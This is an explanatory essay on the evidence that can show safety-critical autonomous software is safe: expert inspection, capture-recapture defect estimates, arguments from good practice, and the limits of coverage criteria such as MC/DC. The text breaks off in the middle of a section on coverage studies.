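# How far review, testing and operating experience can show that safety-critical autonomous software is safe

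## What would it mean to show that autonomous software is safe?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It runs in aircraft controls, railway signals, radiotherapy machines and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Autonomous software chooses its own actions, with little or no human oversight while it runs. Driverless cars are a familiar example. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a research workshop, adds space exploration, nuclear decommissioning and domestic robots. It describes how to assure such systems as an unresolved problem.

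Whoever decides whether a system may go into service cannot expect zero risk. The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that automated driving will always carry some residual risk, because developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet. Showing that software is safe therefore means showing that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level. Setting that level is partly a social question. Evidence that a particular system meets it comes from expert review, tests, simulation, operating records and, sometimes, mathematical proof.

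Engineers divide this work into verification and validation, but they don't always use the terms in the same way. In one common usage, verification checks that the software meets its specification, the statement of what it must and must not do, while validation checks that the specification matches what people need. The book chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* contrasts this with the usage in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, where validation means confirming that the system meets its safety requirements specification, with testing as the main method for software.

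The more useful distinction for weighing evidence is between formal verification and informal validation. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a model of the software meets a precisely stated specification. The proof covers every behaviour the model allows. Informal validation is all other evidence, from code review to millions of miles on the road.

Informal methods can be mathematically rigorous. In statistical testing, engineers draw test cases at random from the conditions the system will face, count the failures and calculate a bound on how often it will fail. But this bound proves nothing about a particular input that nobody tried. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. The exception is a component so small that engineers can try every possible input, in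 which case testing amounts to proof.

### What counts as correct behaviour

Software can meet its specification and still cause an accident. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), an American expert committee's report, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in September 1993. The software blocked reverse thrust unless both the left and right landing gears were under compression, which its designers took to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, overran the runway and hit an embankment, killing a pilot. The software worked as specified, but the real requirement was to block reverse thrust only in the air, and an aircraft can be on the ground without compressing both gears.

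The committee therefore separates requirements, which concern the physical world (no reverse thrust in flight), from the specification, which concerns signals at the software's interface (no reverse thrust without a compression signal). Meeting the specification satisfies the requirements only if certain assumptions about the environment hold. Proving or testing the software against the specification does not check those assumptions.

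Every test also needs a test oracle, which is a way of deciding whether the response was correct. Arithmetic is enough to check a calculator, but driving is harder to judge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) illustrates this with a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, the next few seconds of recorded data can show whether that was right. If it brakes, the data can't show what would have happened without braking, and a safe outcome is not evidence that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened, and the answer then depends partly on how they model other road users.

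Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that fast, cheap computers had made very large numbers of simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the oracle and the test equipment could be trusted had become more important.

Finally, any result holds for an operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Salako and Muhammad cut the domain into narrow slices, such as dry urban daytime driving at a signalled junction, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one software version, and they treat the next speed band as a different slice. This care is needed because failure rates can change with conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) notes, in discussing machine perception, that some recent assessments no longer assume one global rate for this reason. The standard cautionary example is guidance software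 that had been dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket but failed catastrophically on the Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its environment no longer held.

### A claim, and how confident to be in it

No one can therefore judge whether software is safe until someone specifies what it should achieve, where, and how reliably. The National Research Council committee insists on this, and gives the example of a railway signal. It might be tolerable for the signal to show a wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours, because a wrong "go" may kill people rather than just delay a train. Evidence that is ample for the claim about wrong "stop" signals can be nearly worthless for the claim about wrong "go" signals.

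The form of a safety claim depends on what the software does. For software in continuous control, such as a flight control system, the natural measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour or per mile. For a protective function that is mostly idle, such as a reactor shutdown system, it is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. Converting between the two requires assuming how often demands occur. A protection system that fails once in 1,000 demands and faces ten demands a year fails about once a century. If it faces 100 demands a year instead, the same system fails about once a decade.

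Records also have to be detailed enough to support the claim. In a worked example by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would leave out the distinction that matters most for safety. They found that even when such coarse data are used in a deliberately cautious way, the conclusions can be dangerously optimistic.

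Littlewood and Strigini describe the strength of evidence with a (claim, confidence) pair, such as a bound on the failure rate and how sure the assessor is that the bound holds. Neither means much alone, because the same evidence can make an assessor very confident of a modest claim or slightly confident of an ambitious one.

Judging whether autonomous software is safe involves two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain them with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This uncertainty is "in the world", or aleatory, and no amount of study removes it. Someone with an unfamiliar coin is also unsure whether it is fair. That uncertainty is "about the world", or epistemic, and tossing the coin many times will reduce it.

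Software failures can be described by probabilities even though a program does not itself behave randomly. Nobody can predict when traffic, weather and timing will combine into an input that triggers a fault, so the moment of failure is uncertain even if the failure rate is known exactly. In practice the rate is also uncertain, and this second uncertainty can matter far more than the first. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, but sees a 1% chance that the true rate is once in 100,000 hours. The average rate is then about one failure in ten million hours, a hundred times higher than once in a billion, and nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance of the higher rate.

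Statisticians also disagree about what confidence means. In classical statistics, the failure rate is a fixed unknown, and confidence describes how often the method would give a true bound if someone repeated the whole test many times. Bayesians assign probabilities to the failure rate itself, starting with a prior belief and revising it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a direct probability of the event of interest, although the assessor must state a prior. They add that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong.

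### One catastrophe in a billion hours

The best-known safety claim comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. This corresponds to an average probability per flight hour on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less.

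The figure of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, dates from the 1960s, when the British regulators of Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one systems-related accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each to occur once per billion hours.

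Rushby (2011) derives the same number in a second way in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions, the probability of each condition must stay near one in a billion per hour for none to occur in the fleet's lifetime.

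Real fleets are now much larger than that, and the target looks less extreme as they grow. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft flies about 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies about 90 million hours in total. A rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours then gives roughly a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure in that time. At one per million hours, the same fleet could expect about 90. These figures are for a single critical system, and an aircraft has many. If 100 separate failure conditions each occurred at the permitted limit of one per billion hours, the fleet could expect about nine catastrophic failures.

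The target is reasonable as a goal, but whether it applies to software is less straightforward. In 1993, the official wording excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini objected that year that if the number comes from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes. Under current FAA guidance, the numbers apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards, they are not accident-rate goals, and meeting them is not sufficient by itself. For software, the authorities rely largely on evidence of careful development.

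Some experienced engineers reject such numbers for software. They think nobody can measure the probability of a design mistake, and that demanding a figure encourages self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini take the objection seriously but reply that the critics still need to argue that their preferred practices lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a claim about frequency. The reply seems right, but it does not make the frequency easier to measure. The critics' worry about invented numbers is fair at ultra-high reliability, where the requirement is too strict for feasible testing alone to confirm.

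### Why software is not like a bridge

Society trusts bridges, whose failure would be disastrous, without testing each one for a billion hours. The strain in a beam changes smoothly with the load, and this continuity lets engineers take a few measurements and infer a great deal about the loads in between. A bridge with a large safety margin, able to carry several times the heaviest expected traffic, will probably also survive modest errors in the calculations.

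Littlewood and Strigini explain why little of this carries over. Software fails because of design faults, not because it wears out or cracks. These faults are present from the start and cause a failure only when a particular input triggers them. A spare copy, the usual remedy for unreliable hardware, does not help because an identical copy contains the same faults. There is also usually no quantity like load that engineers can double to create a margin. Failures come from specific combinations of events that are hard to foresee. The National Research Council committee describes a car design in which the air bags deployed if the radio was on and the driver pressed the brake while a rear window was moving. Simulation tools caught the fault before any recall was needed. Neither testing the radio, brakes and windows separately nor pressing the brake pedal twice as hard would have found it.

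A program can respond quite differently to two nearly identical inputs, so success on both sides of an untested case is weak evidence that the program will handle that case correctly. Many faults also cause errors extremely rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Learned components, usually neural networks whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules, lack this continuity too. Nolte and colleagues point out that these networks can approximate almost any relationship because they are strongly nonlinear, but that this also means a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

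The contrast with bridges can be exaggerated, because physical structures have design faults too. Littlewood and Strigini say that building the same function in hardware would not solve the problem. If the function is just as complex, the hardware version may be just as hard to validate. Software is different mainly because it lets people build enormously complex things, often with little precedent to learn from.

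### Why not prove the whole system correct?

A proof covering all of a system's behaviours would remove the need to infer from samples, but such a proof is usually out of reach for a complete autonomous system. Nobody has a precise specification of a "pedestrian" that includes a person crouching beside a parked van and excludes a life-size figure on a poster. Learned components may contain up to trillions of interacting parameters, which makes them black boxes even to the engineers who build them. The environment is open, so no model of it is complete. Cost is another obstacle, and the National Research Council committee expected that only components small by the standards of modern software would have compelling evidence of dependability at a reasonable price.

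Only the learned components in that list are specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues stress that a driving system written entirely by hand would have to handle the same open-ended road environment.

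## What can expert review and good engineering practice establish?

When nobody can prove a whole system correct, the obvious substitute is expert review. Reviewers can start with the requirements, before there is any code to run. Tests against the written specification would not have exposed the landing-gear assumption behind the Warsaw accident, but a careful reviewer might have questioned it. Developers also argue indirectly that their software is probably safe because they followed good engineering practice throughout. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but neither yields a failure rate.

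### How an inspection runs

Many formal review methods are variations on one that IBM used in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a five-step process for a team of about four: the designer, the programmer, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project.

1. Overview: the team learns what the design is for. Fagan thought a code inspection could skip this step.
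2. Preparation: each member studies the material alone, along with a list of the error types that recent inspections turned up most often.
3. Inspection meeting: a reader, usually the programmer, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch, while the others ask questions. Once the team recognises an error, the moderator records its type and severity and the reader moves on. Nobody tries to solve it there.
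4. Rework: the designer or programmer fixes the errors.
5. Follow-up: the moderator checks that every issue has a fix. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Checklists keep the questions concrete. One item asks whether the code tests for "on" where it should test for "off".

Inspection is slow. Fagan limited meetings to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that, and his rates for systems code were 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. At those rates, four people spend nearly 60 person-hours on 1,000 lines before fixing any errors.

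Later review practice is mostly less formal. Fagan believed that teams found most errors in the meeting, but Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, reports that reviewers detect most defects while preparing for it. That finding encouraged two-person inspections and inspections with no meeting at all. In much current development, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and one or more colleagues comment on it before it joins the main code. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, found that reviewers there often had to switch between tasks and lacked the background needed to judge a change. Formal inspection is still used where failures have serious consequences. NASA, for example, tells its project managers to carry out and report peer reviews or inspections of requirements, plans and selected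 design items.

### How many defects do reviewers find?

Fagan's best-known figure comes from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testers then found another eight per thousand. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use revealed no more. Inspection accounted for 82% of the known errors, compared with about two thirds in one systems programming case. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, inspectors can find 90% of errors before the first test. All these percentages depend on knowing the total number of errors, but the Aetna total included only errors already found, so any undiscovered errors would lower inspection's share.

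Experimenters can avoid this problem by using programs whose faults they already know. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, gave four small programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 known faults, to 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. Each person used three techniques, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program and compared that with the specification. In functional testing, they chose test cases from the specification without seeing the code. In structural testing, they chose test cases to run every statement in the code.

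The professionals found an average of 5.09 faults per program by reading, 4.47 by functional testing and 3.25 by structural testing. Reading also found faults fastest, at 3.3 an hour against about 1.8 for either kind of testing. This surprised the professionals, who mostly used functional testing in their jobs and thought it the most effective. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other group the three methods did not differ significantly.

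Across all techniques, participants found about half of the faults, though individual results ranged from none of a program's faults to all of them. Years of professional experience correlated only weakly with the number of faults found (0.22). The professionals also estimated that they had found 75% of the faults when they had found 50%, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on expert judgement. Code readers' estimates correlated with their results at 0.79, but functional testers' estimates bore no relation to theirs.

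Code reading has not always outperformed testing. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar experiment with students, replicated eight times. Both testing techniques beat reading, and reading's success varied widely between programs. The structural testers had to exercise every branch, which is more demanding than Basili and Selby's requirement to run every statement, and students may be poorer readers than professionals. Either difference could explain the reversal. There is a stronger case for using both methods than for ranking them, because they tend to catch different faults. Basili and Selby's readers found more faults in the connections between modules, while their functional testers found more in the control flow.

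### AI reviewers

Software agents built on language models now review code as well, but in the best recent measurements they missed most of the defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) turned documented software bugs into pull requests, each containing one known defect, and gave the agents access to the whole code base. The strongest agents identified about a third of the defects, and the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist identified 8.1%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 50% in Basili and Selby's experiment, where people worked on tiny, self-contained programs.

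AI reviewers may still help by noticing things that human reviewers miss. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that the humans suggested, but about 40% of its many additional points were meaningful. Most of these concerned general code quality, so the study provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT can find dangerous faults.

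Evidence from working developers is also mixed. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) followed three industrial projects in which an AI tool reviewed 1,568 pull requests, and developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. A resolved comment did not necessarily identify a real defect, and most of the developers saw only a minor improvement in quality. A controlled study of expert developers, summarised in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), is more informative about safety. Experts given AI-written reviews found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

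### From defects found to defects left

A review that finds 30 defects may have been thorough and left few behind, or it may have caught only a fraction of the defects in very faulty code. The count alone can't distinguish the two. Fagan proposed estimating how many errors remain from the team's past record. If inspections usually catch half of the errors and this one found ten, then about ten remain. But the past record may not apply to new code and, like the Aetna figure, it omits errors that nobody ever found.

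Capture-recapture needs no past record. Ecologists use the method to estimate animal populations by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects, a second, working separately, finds 15, and 10 defects are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that she catches about half of the defects. If her 15 are about half of the total, there are about 30 in all. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so about five remain.

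The calculation assumes that one reviewer is no more likely to find a defect if the other has also found it. In practice, some defects are much easier to find than others. Suppose the code also contains 20 subtle defects that neither reviewer would notice. Their lists would be the same, and the calculation would still give an estimate of five remaining defects when there were actually 25.

The estimate can be far too low even when each reviewer has some chance of finding every defect. Suppose there are 20 easy defects, each of which either reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 16 easy defects and four hard ones, and about 13 defects appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 31 defects, of which the pair have found 27. That leaves an estimated four undiscovered, when the true number is 73. The estimate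 is too low because both reviewers find the same defects easy to spot, even though they have not copied from each other and their arithmetic is correct.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained that when separate teams write the same program, their versions tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder for everyone to handle. Teams can also make the same mistake. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, mentions an experiment in which different teams misunderstood the specification in the same way. Reviewers who share a specification, checklist and training are probably exposed to both problems, and so are two AI reviewers built on the same model.

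The formula can also overestimate the number of defects. If one reviewer concentrates on timing and the other on arithmetic, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Capture-recapture is still useful as a warning to keep looking when the estimate is high, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop.

Even an exact count of the remaining faults would not give a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, point out that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, so an assessor would also need to know how often each one does. Five faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years together cause one failure in 1,000 years, or about 8.8 million hours, which is far better than a single fault that causes a failure every month. If the failures were catastrophic, the rate from those five faults would still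 be more than 100 times the aviation limit of one in a billion hours.

### The argument from good practice

Safety standards prescribe stricter development practices for more critical software, and developers often treat compliance as grounds for claiming the matching level of reliability. In 2000, Littlewood and Strigini found no evidence for this inference. Good practice sometimes produces very unreliable software, although poor practice is unlikely to produce highly reliable software, and nobody has measured how much reliability each practice adds. In 2011, they wrote that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what they could claim from following its recommended practices.

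Such measurements are hard to make. Littlewood explains that a fair comparison of two development methods would require building the same realistic product several times with each, while keeping task difficulty and staff quality constant. Hardly anyone can afford this, so most of the evidence consists of case studies of single projects.

Suppose, though, that a developer does have an excellent record. Littlewood and Strigini worked out in 1993 how much it would be worth. They treated each project as an independent trial with the same unknown probability p of success, where success means that the product really meets its reliability requirement. An assessor with no other knowledge starts by regarding every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes in n projects, Bayes' rule weights each value of p in proportion to pⁿ. The expected value of p is then the integral of pⁿ⁺¹ divided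 by the integral of pⁿ, both from 0 to 1:

(1/(n+2)) ÷ (1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2)

After five successes, the expected chance that the next project fails is 1/7, or 14%. After 20, it is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Reducing it to one in a thousand would take 998 successes without a failure, and no developer of aircraft controls has completed close to that many comparable projects.

A 4.5% chance of missing the requirement also does not measure how badly the software might miss it, and even a small chance of a much higher failure rate can account for most of the risk.

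An assessor could reasonably start with a more favourable view of p, because engineers know a good deal about why design reviews and careful testing work. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a stronger starting belief gives a stronger conclusion. But then nearly all of the confidence comes from that belief, and one more successful project adds almost nothing. Someone also has to justify the belief, and Littlewood and Strigini thought the evidence for most methods was too thin for this.

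In other respects, their assumptions favor the developer. They assume that the projects are similar, but there is no accepted measure of how similar an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire control system. They also assume that past products counted as successes really met their requirements. A product that has not failed yet may still fall short of a one-in-a-billion requirement, and years can pass before anyone finds out.

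### What good practice does support

Some industries with long traditions of careful engineering have produced extremely reliable software. In 2000, Littlewood and Strigini cited about four potentially safety-related failures per hundred million hours for certain control and monitoring systems, and a tentative estimate of one to ten failures per hundred million hours for some avionics software. Those figures became available only after very long use, and they don't show which practices made the software reliable, but it is hard to believe that the practices had no effect. Evidence about process is probably most useful for rejecting systems, because an assessor has good reason to reject a system if its team cannot show that it reviewed its requirements or tracked its fixes.

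Careful development can also support the claim that software contains no faults. Littlewood admits that his position here looks contradictory. He might believe that a very simple program could never fail, yet he would not believe that a program failed only once in a billion hours, although the first claim is stronger. If a program is simple enough to understand completely, its developer can argue step by step that it has no design faults. But a developer who quotes a tiny failure rate concedes that there may be faults and then has to show that their effect is almost unimaginably small, which no review can do.

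In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that because good practice aims to avoid and remove faults, it is evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program is fault-free, and does not support any particular failure rate above zero. This probability is useful for software with a long working life, because a program with a 95% chance of being fault-free has at least a 95% chance of never failing from a design fault, however many hours it runs. Such a probability is hard to justify. Their 1993 paper suggested that convincing statistics on large numbers of small, similar programs could help, but those statistics would provide little evidence about a large program with few precedents.

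### Reviewing a learned component

The central step of Fagan's method, in which a reader paraphrases every piece of logic and follows every branch, does not work for a perception network in a driverless car. Reviewers can inspect the short, ordinary code that loads an image and multiplies the numbers, but the behaviour that matters for safety depends on the learned parameters. These contain no explicit rule, such as "if this is a pedestrian, brake", for a reviewer to check. Researchers can sometimes identify what parts of a network respond to, but this falls well short of a complete account of its decisions that reviewers could compare with a specification.

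Reviewers can still examine a good deal of what went into the network:

- **Training data.** They can ask whether the data include night, snow, wheelchairs and people crouching beside vans, whether the labelling instructions make sense, and whether test images have leaked into the training set.
- **Training procedure.** They can check how heavily training penalises a missed pedestrian compared with a false alarm, how the developers chose the final version, and whether anyone could reproduce it.
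- **Architecture.** They can spot designs that could not do the job. A network that sees one still image at a time has no direct way to measure how fast a cyclist is moving, and one that shrinks its images too far will lose distant pedestrians altogether.

These checks can expose serious mistakes, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen labels in a set of ten million and find no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 10,000 wrong labels. Those errors could all involve the same rare kind of pedestrian. Even if every label were correct, the reviewers would not know what the network had learned from them.

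A perception network will misread some scenes even in familiar conditions, so the probability that it is perfect is effectively zero. Developers therefore cannot argue that it is probably perfect, as they can for very simple software. Someone has to run the network to find out how often it makes dangerous mistakes, because reviewers cannot determine this by reading.

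## What does a test coverage figure show?

Testers usually measure how much of a program they have exercised by coverage, the percentage of its parts that ran at least once during testing. Projects report figures such as 95% statement coverage or 100% branch coverage, but experiments over the past 25 years give only limited support for using these figures to judge the quality of the testing.

### From statements to MC/DC

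A simple emergency braking rule might be "brake if A and (B or C)", where A means the car is moving, B means the radar reports an obstacle, and C means the camera reports one. TTF denotes a test in which A and B are true and C is false.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. If the code consists of this rule and a command to brake, the single test TTF reaches 100%, because it evaluates the rule and then brakes. Full branch coverage also requires the tests to take both ways out of every decision, so in at least one test the car must not brake. Adding FTF achieves that, although the camera has still not reported an obstacle in any test. Avionics engineers usually speak of decision coverage, which is nearly the same but includes true-or-false expressions that the program calculates without branching on them.

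A stricter coverage criterion might require each condition to be true in one test and false in another. Two tests, TTT and FFF, would also satisfy it. But they would give the same results if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", or the reverse, anywhere in the rule, so they could not expose such a mistake.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation authorities expect for the most critical airborne software, closes this gap. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Four tests do this for the braking rule:

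| Test | A: moving | B: radar | C: camera | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFT and TFF only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. These four tests use half of the eight possible combinations, and the fraction needed falls quickly as the number of conditions grows. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC typically needs only about 11 tests. The four tests also catch swapped operators. If the programmer had written "A and B and C", for example, the car would fail to brake in TTF.

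Now suppose the specification also required the car to brake when a third sensor, a lidar, reports an obstacle, and the programmer forgot this requirement. The code still reads "A and (B or C)". The same four tests give 100% MC/DC, and if the lidar reports nothing in any of them, all four pass. But the car would drive into an obstacle that only the lidar had detected. A coverage tool counts the conditions in the code, so it can't report a missing one. A tester working from the specification might write a test for the lidar, but only if the specification mentions the lidar requirement.

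### Filling gaps in a satellite's tests

The best-known evidence in favour of MC/DC comes from a small scientific satellite called HETE-2. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, studied the testing of its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of code whose failure could have caused the loss of the satellite. The testers first wrote functional tests and ran them with a spacecraft simulator. These tests exposed several errors, including missing conditions and a threshold set a thousand times too high. The testers then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests to cover what the first set had missed.

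Most of the gaps were in code for handling errors, which is hard to reach in a simulation where nothing breaks. The software passed most of the new tests, but some exposed mistakes. When a test selected an invalid magnetometer reading, the code for handling that error crashed. When one sun sensor had a data error, the software discarded the readings from all the sun sensors, which made sense for a brief dropout but not for a permanent failure.

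Another mistake involved the variable that recorded whether the satellite's solar paddles were open. The developers had changed it from a single yes-or-no value to four bits, one for each paddle, but parts of the code still used the old form. After the paddles opened, the software would have used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite. The functional simulations had not revealed this because the effect on the satellite's behaviour was too small to notice.

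The results are good evidence for measuring coverage but weaker evidence for MC/DC specifically. The one error that Dupuy and Leveson cite as detectable only with MC/DC was harmless. Decision coverage could have caught the paddle error, although they point out that this depended on the expression containing an "or" instead of an "and". Only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest, MC/DC and decision coverage are identical. The coverage work took about 40% of all testing time, and the study did not test whether spending that time on extra tests chosen in some other way would have worked as well.

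### Tests written only to reach the number

The satellite's testers used coverage to check tests they had written for other reasons. Tools can now generate tests solely to reach a coverage target, which is tempting when a standard demands 100%. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens when developers do this.

They used seven systems: four pieces of avionics software from the manufacturer Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 copies of each system, each with one small seeded fault, such as a wrong operator. A model checker, which systematically searches a system's possible behaviours, generated tests to satisfy MC/DC. The researchers trimmed these to a small set with the same coverage and compared it with random tests of the same total length.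 The generated tests reached between 91% and 100% MC/DC. The table shows the median percentage of seeded faults that each approach detected.

| System | MC/DC tests, checking outputs only | Random tests, checking outputs only | MC/DC tests, checking all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 88.6% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 100.0% |
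| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 72.3% |
| Infusion pump, dosing | 31.6% | 11.3% | 69.6% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 78.9% |

When only outputs were checked, random tests found more faults than the tests generated to satisfy MC/DC on all four avionics systems. On the first cockpit display system, tests with 100% MC/DC missed more than 80% of the faults. The generated tests were usually only one or two steps long and left most inputs at their default values, which was just enough to satisfy the criterion. Random tests did much worse than the MC/DC tests on the other three systems, where large parts of the software become active only after a specific sequence of events that random inputs rarely produce. Even on those systems, the MC/DC tests missed more than half of the faults.

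The infusion pump also came with ten real faults from an earlier version, most of them omissions. In one, if the pump was stopped during a dose the patient had requested, the lockout period never began, so the patient could request another dose as soon as the pump restarted. The researchers could not tell which fault had made a given test fail, so they counted failing tests instead. For the dosing software, with checks on outputs only, a median of 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. This fits the lidar example, since no criterion based on existing code requires tests of missing code.

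Coverage worked better as a check on tests produced in another way. Gay and colleagues selected tests from a random pool until the selection matched the coverage of the whole pool. In the avionics systems, these tests usually detected slightly more faults than the same amount of purely random testing. For vertical flight guidance, they detected 81.9% of faults, compared with 76.6% for purely random testing. Gay and colleagues recommend generating tests first and then using coverage to find what the tests missed, much as the satellite's testers did.

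### What the test oracle contributes

The first and last columns of results in the table come from the same kind of tests, with the same coverage, but use different test oracles. For the first column, the researchers compared only the system's outputs with the correct values, while for the last they also compared every internal variable. Checking the internal variables too raised detection from 18.6% to 88.6% on the first cockpit display system.

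The tests had run the faulty code and produced wrong internal values, but these often had no effect on the output. In the braking rule, for example, an error in calculating "B or C" makes no difference while the car is stationary, because A is false and the car will not brake anyway. Gay and colleagues also tried a stricter version of MC/DC, which requires each condition's effect to reach an output that the testers check. Checking outputs alone then caught 90.5% of the faults in the same display system. The stricter tests are harder to generate, and for the docking model they met only about half of the criterion's requirements.

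Coverage records what ran, whether or not anybody checked the result. A team could delete every check from its tests and the coverage figure would stay the same. Researchers who deliberately insert faults into a program can check results unusually well, because the original program supplies the right answer for every variable. In an ordinary project, someone has to work out those answers, and Gay and colleagues consider that doing so for all internal variables is often prohibitively expensive. The testers of a driverless car may not even be able to say whether it should have braked.

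### Raising coverage by rewriting the code

Developers can also make full coverage easier to reach without changing what the program does. Suppose a programmer splits the braking rule into two steps. The first calculates X as "B or C", and the second brakes if "A and X". Each decision now has only two conditions, and the tests FTF, FFT, TFF and TTT give full MC/DC on this version.

Now suppose the specification was "B and C", and the programmer typed "or" by mistake. All four tests would still pass. The car is stationary in the first two, so it does not brake under either rule. In TFF neither sensor reports an obstacle, and in TTT both do, so the two rules again give the same result. These tests would not satisfy MC/DC on the unsplit rule. A set that did would have to include TTF or TFT, which would expose the error.

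*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect on four real avionics systems, each written in one version with compact, complex decisions and another with those decisions split up. Full coverage of the compact versions took between about two and 17 times as many tests as full coverage of the split versions. Tests generated for the split versions achieved only 13% to 68% MC/DC on the compact versions, and detected between 18% and 99% fewer faults in them than tests generated for the compact versions did.

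Programmers often split decisions for good reasons, such as making code easier to read, but because split decisions need less testing, programmers also have a reason to split them for the sake of the figure. Gay and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on a compact version of the code, whatever form the developers prefer. Without knowing how the code is structured, an assessor can't tell how demanding "100% MC/DC" was. It was easy to reach for the satellite's code because most of the decisions had a single condition.

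### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) ran the most-discussed experiment on ordinary software, reported in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They made 31,000 test suites for five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines by drawing random subsets of 3 to 3,000 of the developers' own tests. They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of seeded faults it detected.

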